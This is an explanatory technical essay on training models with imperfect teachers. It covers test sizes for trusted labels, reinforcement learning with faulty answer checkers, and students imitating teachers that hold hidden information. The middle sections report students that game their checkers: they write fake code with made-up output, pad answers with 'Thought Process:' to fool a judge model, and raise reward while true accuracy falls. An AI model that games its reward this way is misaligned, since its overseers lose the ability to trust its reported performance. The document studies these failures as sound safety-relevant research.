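Xu and colleagues turned the crossover into a rule for deciding whether to use a teacher. They train one student on expert labels alone and another almost entirely on weak labels, then compare the two on the same expert-labelled validation images. They add the weak labels only if the second student does better. The rule correctly predicted whether adding weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear. However, many of those effects were large, and with only 10 or 20 expert labels the rule sometimes gave different answers for different training runs.

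Methods designed to resist wrong labels reduced the damage without removing it. With 1,000 expert labels on skin lesions, the best of these methods reached 0.755, well below the 0.854 reached with expert labels alone.

### How many trusted examples a test needs

The same comparison works for any teacher. A developer tests the trained student and the teacher-free baseline on the same trusted examples, which neither has used in training, and counts the examples that only the student gets right and those that only the baseline gets right. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard test for such paired results. It uses only these two counts, because examples that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better.

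Suppose the teacher has left the student's true accuracy five points below the baseline's, as in the shop example, and exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of examples. The baseline alone is then right on 12.5% and the student alone on 7.5%. If each example scores +1 when only the baseline is right, −1 when only the student is right and 0 otherwise, the average score is 0.05 and the average squared score is 0.20, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975.

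The formula for the number of examples, given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is:

examples needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Here the result is 7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 examples. Testing the models on separate sets would take nearly 1,100 examples per model if their accuracies were 80% and 75%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this gain from pairing "free".

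The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks. If the models still differ in correctness on 20% of examples, the requirements are:

| True loss of accuracy | Trusted examples needed |
|---|---|
| 12 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 620 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |

A hundred examples would therefore be enough to catch the 25-point loss on question types, but would miss a five-point loss about four times in five. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20 of the hundred, the baseline has to be the right one on at least 15 of those for an exact test to reach the 5% level. Even if the two models tied, a true loss of almost nine points would still be possible. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) shows how misleading small tests can be in practice. A small difference between two methods on a 900-question test changed sign in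 35.8% of random 200-question subsets.

A developer can detect a smaller loss with the same number of labels by first running both models on unlabelled examples and then labelling only those on which they disagree. Examples on which the models agree can't affect the comparison. On a yes-or-no task, the 620 examples above would need only about 124 trusted labels, and 100 labels used this way would be enough to detect a loss of about 5.6 points instead of 12. The unlabelled examples must still be a random sample, and the developer has to label either all the disagreements or a random selection of them.

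The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Ten emails from one customer provide less evidence than one email from each of ten customers, especially if the student's new mistakes all concern the same subject. For one pair of language models, Kotawala found that allowing for such clustering raised the number of questions required from 432 to 13,621. The test also compares two particular trained models, and another training run might give a different result. In the replication by Zhang and colleagues, the score for film reviews with 50 correct examples per class had a standard deviation of three points across runs.

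### When trusted labels are hard to get

Trusted labels may be unavailable for the tasks where this check matters most. If people could label a task reliably, they might not need a weaker teacher, and unlabelled data alone isn't always enough to tell which teacher is better. But sometimes the only obstacle is cost, and a company that can't afford expert labels for 50,000 training examples may still be able to pay several experts to spend an hour on each of 124 disagreements.

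The trusted labels can contain some errors. If 10% of them are wrong at random on a yes-or-no task, a five-point loss looks like a four-point loss, and the test needs about 970 examples instead of 620 to detect it. Systematic errors are more dangerous because, if the experts make the same mistakes as the teacher, the test will count those mistakes as correct when the student repeats them.

When even experts can't judge the hard cases, a developer can test on easier ones. A drop in accuracy on those is good evidence of harm, but finding no drop is only mildly reassuring. Suppose 70% of examples are easy, and training lowers the student's accuracy by one point on those and 15 points on the rest. The overall drop is 5.2 points, but a test on easy examples has to detect a drop of one point, which takes about 3,900 examples even if the models differ on only 5% of them. OpenAI's chess models showed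 a similar split after training on easy puzzles. Xu and colleagues tested their decision rule only on trusted and unlabelled images from the same source, so it may not work when the trusted examples are easier than the rest.

Some correct answers become known only later, so a developer can record both models' predictions now and score them once a biopsy result arrives or a customer escalates a complaint. These outcomes may cover only some of the cases. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, for example, so a student that has learned to dismiss dangerous lesions could appear to do well. Following up a random sample of the cases where the models disagree avoids this bias, where that is practical and ethical.

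## Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers

A student trained on reward alone makes a good teacher-free baseline when the checks on its answers are nearly always right. When they are often wrong, the answer key or checking program is itself an imperfect teacher. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives many examples. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Tests for computer programs tend to make the opposite error, accepting programs that don't work.

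Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually follows a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The student writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, a single number for the whole answer instead of the score for each token that a teacher model gives in on-policy distillation.
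4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The student therefore learns from comparisons within the group. A checker that accepts everything teaches it nothing, because every advantage is zero.

### When learning goes into reverse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how many mistakes a checker can make before training does harm. Suppose the checker rewards a right answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), and a share p of the student's answers are wrong. The average reward is then:

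average = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR

Subtracting this average from what each kind of answer can expect to earn gives:

right answers: TPR − average = p × J

wrong answers: FPR − average = −(1 − p) × J

where J = TPR − FPR. If J is positive, right answers earn more than the average and spread. If J is negative, wrong answers do. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

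If a checker rewards 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. A student that is right half the time then gets an average reward of 0.45, with right answers averaging 0.25 above that and wrong answers 0.25 below. With a perfect checker both gaps would be 0.5, so the student still learns from this one, but about half as fast. If the checker instead rewards 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.2. The average reward is then 0.5, right answers fall 0.1 below it, and each round of training makes wrong answers a little more common.

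In the simplest version of the theory, p changes at a rate proportional to:

−J × p² × (1 − p)² / standard deviation

As long as J stays positive, p shrinks towards zero, however noisy the checker is. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the student without changing where it ends up. The formula also gives a rate of zero when p is 1, because a student that never produces a right answer has none to reinforce.

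Some training set-ups penalize the student for moving away from its untrained state, as measured by KL divergence. The student then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, which is better than where it started if J is positive and worse if J is negative. The penalty prevents total collapse, but it also means that random errors can lower the final score as well as delay reaching it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random errors lowered the score by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

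### Testing the threshold on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then changed the result at random to produce the TPR and FPR they wanted. These are the shares of 594 held-out problems that the student solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs:

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved | Change from the untrained student |
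|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The boundary matches the theory. With J at −0.1, the student lost nearly all the ability it had before training. This loss may have been faster than the theory implies, because failing students can write longer answers and the software gave no reward to answers over the length limit.

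The results for positive J are less conclusive. All these students did better than before training but worse than the one trained with correct rewards, and training stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to tell whether they would have caught up. In the two rows with J at 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones, so J doesn't capture everything that affects the outcome.

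### One wrong answer that always earns the reward

The theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded, but real checkers miss some kinds of errors more often than others, and a student can learn to make those errors.

Suppose half of a student's answers are right, 5% use a trick that always fools the checker, and the other 45% are wrong in ways the checker always catches. The checker rewards 80% of right answers. The trick makes up a tenth of the wrong answers, so the false-positive rate is 10%, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and training looks safe. The average reward is 0.45. Right answers earn 0.35 more than that, but the trick earns 0.55 more and spreads faster. Once the ordinary mistakes have disappeared, the average reward is above 0.8, so right answers earn less than average. Every remaining wrong answer now uses the trick, which makes the false-positive rate 100% and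 J −0.2. The checker is the same, but its false-positive rate has risen because the student's mix of wrong answers has changed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with long sums of decimal numbers. They started from a perfect checker and added one fault at a time, such as accepting any answer that contained a particular word. The students were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B:

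| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Untrained student, sampled as in training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| *Untrained student, sampled less randomly* | 53.3% | 28.3% |

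Only the "python" students ended up worse than they started. The others learned less than they would have with a perfect checker. Sampling the untrained Qwen student's answers less randomly raised its score by 33 points, which left the "Certainly" student only 11 points ahead.

The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. A student can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but students rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like code, followed by a made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the phrase. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the rest.

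The phrase's frequency at the start of training also matters. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. When the checker accepted every answer containing it, accuracy fell to about 2%, and the student repeated its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the student trained with that phrase reached 89% accuracy. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tended to leave the student stuck at a middling score, because once every answer contains the phrase, every answer gets the reward and the student can't learn anything more from it.

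A checker that makes fewer mistakes can produce worse students. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth, students stopped improving. When it accepted only the errors on one side of the truth, it made fewer mistakes but the students did worse, apparently because training pushed them steadily towards that side.

Rejecting correct answers did much less harm, even when the pattern of rejections was extreme. One checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to do math in Chinese.

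Egashira and colleagues planted these faults deliberately, but students also find faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a student whose judge, another language model, tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning. Eventually 94% of the student's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

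### Two papers with opposite titles

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang challenged earlier reports that students could learn from answer keys that were entirely wrong. They examined the key from one of those reports, which consisted of supposedly wrong answers written by the student itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of 20 answers they picked at random, eight were right. Some problems had several correct answers but the original key listed only one, and some right answers were in a form that the checker didn't recognise.

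To clean the key, they had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, compared the "wrong" answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 look for matches that the comparison had missed. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the GPT-5 judge.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this key and compared it with three other versions of the model: one trained on correct answers, one left untrained, and one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right. This format-only reward is a useful baseline because it carries no information about which answers are correct. The model trained on wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points below the one trained on correct answers, and no better than the format-only one. It beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt per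 problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

This student did about as well as the format-only student, although it should have collapsed according to the J threshold. An answer key with no right answers never rewards a right answer. But the theory treats each question separately, and a student can also learn habits that help on every question, such as ending with a clearly marked answer. Those habits probably explain why this student didn't collapse.

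An answer key of random whole numbers did far more damage. The student scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training, even though Zhu and Kang stopped training early to avoid a worse collapse. Few answers match a random number, and nearly all that do are wrong, so the student would have received very little reward, and almost none of it for correct answers.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on another 90. In their main experiment, each group of answers to a problem had a fixed chance, the noise level, of having all its test results reversed, with a new draw each time the problem came up. At noise levels up to 20%, the average score late in training was within one point of the 0.890 reached with correct rewards. At 30%, it was about two points lower than with correct rewards.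 With so few test problems and only three to six runs per setting, the true losses could be larger. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The table compares the two papers' main results. The figures for Plesner and colleagues use each run's best checkpoint, which flatters every run somewhat.

| Study | Fault in the reward | Compared with correct rewards | Compared with the untrained student |
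|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Every label is one of the student's own wrong answers | 8.5–10 points lower | Higher on one attempt, up to 6.1 points lower on several |
| Zhu and Kang | Every label is a random number | Lower still | 6.7–27.8 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups reversed | 2 points lower | 39 points higher |
| Plesner and colleagues | 50% of groups reversed | 30 points lower | 11 points higher |
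| Plesner and colleagues | A 4-billion-parameter model judges the code | 20 points lower | 22 points higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. Reversing all the results in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the correct one. At 30% noise, it is 40% of its correct size and still has the right sign. These errors are random, so they average out over repeated attempts at a problem. An error in the answer key is the same on every attempt, so J is negative on that problem throughout training, even if the average over all problems is well above zero. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were also answers that the student already tended to give. The student earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one because it could easily reproduce its own mistakes.

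Gupta and Joshi give the same explanation. The results of the other two papers are also closer than their titles suggest. With 10% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's student lost an average of 1.5 points, and Plesner and colleagues' best scores fell by about 0.6 points at the same noise level. At 50%, Plesner and colleagues' student lost more. Its score fell by 30 points when half of all groups were reversed, while Zhu and Kang's students, trained with five newer algorithms on a half-wrong key, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below one trained on clean labels. That makes sense if skills carry over between problems. With a half-wrong key, the student is still rewarded for right answers on the correctly labeled half of the problems, whereas reversing half the groups at random removes the signal everywhere. Even then, the student could learn to format its code properly, because badly formatted answers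 were still penalized.

Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise, since it preserves the contrast between good and bad answers in each group. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Scores were also lower than 0.891 when models judged the answers. The student peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising.

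Students differ in how many wrong labels they can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used fixed wrong labels, replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistake. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most students did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen coped with 70% on mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama. Zhu and Kang's claim that no level of noise is safe therefore seems too strong, at least if small losses are acceptable. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar difference between models for random errors. Qwen2.5-7B lost under four points when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

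### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported a gain that the J threshold seems to rule out. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so J was zero, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, supposedly incorrect labels (which Zhu and Kang later cleaned) by 24.1, and a format-only reward by 13.8. Other model families gained little or got worse.

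*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the paper argues that clipping makes the model do more of what it already does most. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on these problems.

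Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains from spurious rewards to shortcuts through memorised answers.

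Much of the improvement may also come from a poor baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen could get most of its apparent gain without training if the researchers left out the chat template, the standard wrapping around a prompt. Leaving out the template did not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and random and incorrect rewards eventually lowered its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one that has worked examples in its prompt.

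Poor prompts and memorised tests don't seem to explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, and that they harm an accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this account on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, when it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the same mistakes were reinforced in each. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With a different set of answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Something in the later model itself must have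 made it gain more.

Individual runs can end far from these averages by chance. In the first comparison, the later version started at 13.5% and ended at 18% on average, but one of its 16 runs reached 80%. A paper that reported only its best run could make random rewards appear to work very well.

Mao and colleagues think that random rewards can bring out skills a model has but doesn't reliably use. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. If they are right, the rewards add no knowledge, and a student with no suitable skills to bring out can only stay the same or get worse.

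### Correcting the reward or cleaning the labels

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

For the checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 for an accepted answer and (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4 for a rejected one. A right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, just as with a perfect checker. The correction has to come after GRPO's own rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it. Because the correction divides by J, it also magnifies chance variation when J is small.

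A variant needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a small second model. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised a student's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the checker reject certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Zhu and Kang gave this variant the true error rates for a key that was half wrong, and it did no better than ordinary training. The variant assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, and the error rates don't identify which answers in the key are wrong.

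Cleaning the labels worked much better. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that human annotators had made mistakes in 372 of them. They corrected these by hand, and a second person checked each correction. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. This is the best evidence that ordinary human errors matter, but it doesn't show whether the original labels left the models worse than they were before training.

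A developer who can't remove every error from the rewards can use a trusted checker on some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, students that would otherwise have stalled kept improving when a perfect checker was used on one step in ten. The "python" student still collapsed at that rate and needed the perfect checker on every other step. Even with the perfect checker, students usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct work.

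Fixing a known loophole helps until the student finds another. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by those tricks, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the improved judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The survey therefore recommends measuring a checker's error rates on the student's own answers at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score falls, the student is learning the checker's mistakes.

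## A teacher that sees what its student cannot

A teacher that makes no mistakes can still harm a student if it acts on information the student doesn't have. Developers often create such teachers deliberately. For example, a developer training a robot in a simulated house can easily write a program that reads the simulator's map and always takes the shortest path, but the robot will have only a camera. Researchers call the teacher's extra knowledge privileged information. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues show that a student copying such a teacher can end up guessing at random. The imitation gap is their term for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student learns from it.

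### The locked door

The main example has four doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code. Entering the right code earns a reward of 1, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other three doors are unlocked. One hides a reward of 2 and the other two each hide a penalty of −2, and the good door changes at random each time. The teacher knows which door is good, so it always earns 2. The student doesn't know, so its best policy is to learn the code by trial and error and then earn 1 every time.

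A student that imitates the teacher sees it open each unlocked door a third of the time and never sees it open the locked one. The student therefore learns to pick an unlocked door at random. This perfectly imitates a perfect teacher, but it earns an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. An untrained student that chooses among all four doors at random does better, earning about −0.5, because it sometimes picks the locked door, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

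Training on reward after imitation may not repair the damage. A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose each digit of the code is 0, 1 or 2, and the student gets 100 practice attempts. It guesses codes at random, always uses the right one once it finds it, and otherwise doesn't change its behaviour. Without imitation, it tries each door 25% of the time. After imitation, it tries the locked door 1% of the time and each of the others 33%. The expected rewards at the end are:

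| Possible codes | Imitation alone | Reward alone | Imitation, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one digit) | −0.67 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| 9 (two digits) | −0.67 | 0.91 | −0.48 |
| 59,049 (ten digits) | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.66 |

With nine codes, a student that skipped imitation has a 1 in 36 chance of finding the code on each attempt and a 94% chance of finding it within 100 attempts. For a student that imitated first, the chance falls to 1 in 900 on each attempt and 11% within 100.

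A real student would also learn from the penalties, and could come to prefer the locked door before finding the code. Imitation slows this learning too. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, the average update towards an action is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the student's average reward. For the locked door with a long code, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 without imitation and 0.01 × 0.66 = 0.0066 after imitation, about a nineteenth as much.

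Weihs and colleagues ran the experiment with a ten-digit code and about 300,000 training steps. A student trained with reward alone scored 0, which is what a student earns if it always picks the locked door and never finds the code. Imitation alone scored about −0.6, and three versions of imitation followed by reward scored between −0.17 and −0.5, all worse than the student that had no teacher.

### Why the student learns an average

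The result follows from the loss that imitation minimizes. Let s be the full situation and o the part of it that the student observes. The teacher chooses action a with probability T(a|s) and the student with probability π(a|o). Imitation minimizes the cross-entropy, averaged over situations:

loss = average of −Σ T(a|s) log π(a|o)

where the sum is over actions. Now take all the situations that look the same to the student. The student's probabilities are the same in every one, so only the teacher's vary, and averaging over these situations gives:

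−Σ T̄(a|o) log π(a|o)

where T̄(a|o) is the teacher's average probability for action a across them. This expression equals the entropy of T̄, which the student can't change, plus the KL divergence from T̄ to π, which is zero only when π = T̄. The best possible imitator therefore plays the teacher's average. The proof assumes that the student can learn any policy based on its own observations, so a larger network or more data would not help.

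Cross-entropy corresponds to forward KL. Reverse KL leads to a geometric average instead, but that also treats the three unlocked doors alike.

Averaging does no harm if the teacher would act the same way in all the situations that the student can't tell apart. It does the most harm when the student needs to find something out, because a teacher that already knows it never shows how to find it out. In another example from the paper, the student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only the next square. The teacher knows which end. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. An imitator has seen the teacher go left half the time and right half the time, so it steps at random until it sees an end. If each end is ten squares away, the sensible student needs 19 steps on average to reach the goal, and the imitator needs 91.

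Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. Students learned nearly optimal policies from teachers with the same range of vision. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther than they could, although the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students.

### Imitating only where imitation can work

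Their remedy, ADVISOR, uses the teacher's advice where the student can reproduce it and reward elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the student's network, called the auxiliary actor, and train it only to imitate the teacher from the student's observations.
2. At each step, calculate the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary actor's.
3. Convert this into a weight, w = exp(−α × KL), where a larger α makes the weight fall faster as the mismatch grows.
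4. Train the student's main output, which chooses its actions, on w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss.

When the student chooses a door, the auxiliary actor can do no better than give each unlocked door a probability of one third. The teacher gives one door a probability of 1, so the KL divergence is ln 3, or about 1.10. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is 1/81, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. If the auxiliary actor gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.99, the weight would be 0.96.

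ADVISOR scored 1 on the doors, the best possible result for a student. Reward can teach the student to choose the locked door, but a student trained on reward alone found the code too rarely. The teacher probably helped by supplying the code once the student had chosen the locked door. Because the code is the same every time, the auxiliary actor can learn to reproduce that advice, and the weight on imitation rises. Consistent with this, a version of ADVISOR that learned from recordings, in which the teacher never opens the locked door, scored 0. Versions that began with a period of ordinary imitation scored about −0.1.

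Weihs and colleagues also tested students in grids crossed by rivers of lava, where the teacher had a full map and the student saw only a small area. The maximum score in these grids is 1. Each figure is for the best method of its kind:

| Task | Reward alone | Imitation alone | Imitation and reward | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
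| Lava, teacher acts randomly near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Lava, dark until the student turns on a light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the ordinary lava grids, the teacher's extra knowledge did little harm, and students without a teacher learned nothing. In the dark grids, imitation failed because the teacher could find its way in the dark and never used the light switch.

ADVISOR can ignore random advice because the auxiliary actor can't predict it. But the auxiliary actor can learn to reproduce a systematic error, and ADVISOR will then give that error nearly full weight.

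The results in realistic simulated homes are more mixed. When the task was to find a type of object, such as a baseball bat, students trained on reward alone succeeded 31.6% of the time, those trained by imitation 13.6%, and those trained on the sum of the two losses 19.8%. ADVISOR reached 29.9%, so it removed most of the harm but did not beat reward alone. Its paths were slightly more efficient, though, and it learned faster, succeeding 22.7% of the time after a tenth of the training, compared with 11.1% for reward alone. When the task was to reach a given location, ADVISOR was clearly best, with a success rate of 88.2% compared with 79.0% for reward alone.

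### Training the teacher to suit the student

ADVISOR does not change the teacher. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, instead train the teacher to use only information the student can also obtain. They compared this with learning from reward alone and with four earlier methods that use a privileged teacher.

In their Corners task, the agent starts in the middle of a small grid and has to reach one of the four corners. The teacher sees which corner is the target, but the student has to search. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and the student only the three in front of it, so the student has to turn and look, which the teacher never needs to do. CollectHealth involves finding boxes in a room, and QuarterCheetah involves making a simulated robot run while seeing only half of the picture. The first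 three columns give success rates and the last gives total reward:

| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded teacher actions | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| Copying the teacher's advice on its own moves | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Reward plus imitation | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| From a teacher penalized for actions that are hard to copy | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
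| Reward alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |

Students trained on reward alone beat all four earlier methods on Corners, TunnelVision and QuarterCheetah, and succeeded every time on the first two. Adding the teacher's advice to the same kind of reward removed nearly all of the reward's benefit. When Mammadov and colleagues repeated the experiment without the difference in information between teacher and student, all four earlier methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, so the hidden information accounts for most of the harm.

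RAIL first trains two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists nearly identical when they describe the same moment and different when they describe different moments. The student's observations don't show the target corner, so the teacher's list can match the student's only if it leaves the corner out. RAIL then trains a single policy from reward, using the teacher's lists as input. Because these lists don't include the target's location, the policy has to learn to search. After training, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

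The method works only if reward can't change the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let reward change them, the teacher still succeeded every time on Corners, but the student's success rate fell to 0.28. The encoder had presumably started to include the target again, since that helps the teacher earn more reward. In the normal version, a separate network trained to read the target corner from the teacher's list was right 25.4% of the time, about chance level, while one trained to read the agent's position was always right.

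RAIL needs matching pairs of teacher and student observations, which are easy to record in a simulator but may be hard to get elsewhere.

### How much a language-model teacher should reveal

With language models, a developer can try to control a teacher's use of hidden information simply by asking. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, developed a method called LEAP, in which a teacher with hidden information corrects the student's failed attempts and the student trains on the corrections. Their analysis gives a lower limit on the performance of the best student found over several rounds:

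student's average reward ≥ teacher's average reward − H × (ε + γ)

Here ε measures how far the teacher's actions are from those of the student's best available policy, H is the reward lost by departing from the teacher's actions, and γ is an error from the student's learning that shrinks with more rounds of training. Information hidden from the student raises the teacher's reward but can also raise ε, which more training doesn't reduce. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum for the student's performance, so a large ε doesn't prove that the student will do badly.

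Choudhury and Sodhi tested the trade-off in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher, GPT-4o, knew where everything was. The student, Llama3-8B, had already trained on demonstrations and completed 65.7% of new tasks. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts that told the teacher to use progressively more of its hidden information. After one round of corrections, the student's success rate rose to 73.1% with the most cautious teacher and 91% with the middle one, but fell to 5.2% with the teacher that used its information most freely.

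The best teacher used its knowledge to choose the correction but justified it with reasons the student could have thought of. If a phone was on the desk, the teacher suggested searching the desk because people often leave phones there. The student learned where to look first, which is useful in any house. The least cautious teacher stated where things were, which a student can't learn to work out for itself. In this case, prompting alone turned severe harm into a large gain, but the developer had to find the right level of caution by testing.

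### Models that teach themselves from a worked solution

In 2026, many researchers adopted on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a form of on-policy distillation that doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher. The teacher and student are copies of the same model, but only the teacher sees a worked solution to each problem.

Seeing the solution helps the teacher. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model took over from failed attempts partway through and reached the right answer 77% of the time when it was shown the solution, compared with 37% when it wasn't. But the paper also proves that, under forward KL, the student again learns the teacher's average over whatever the student can't see.

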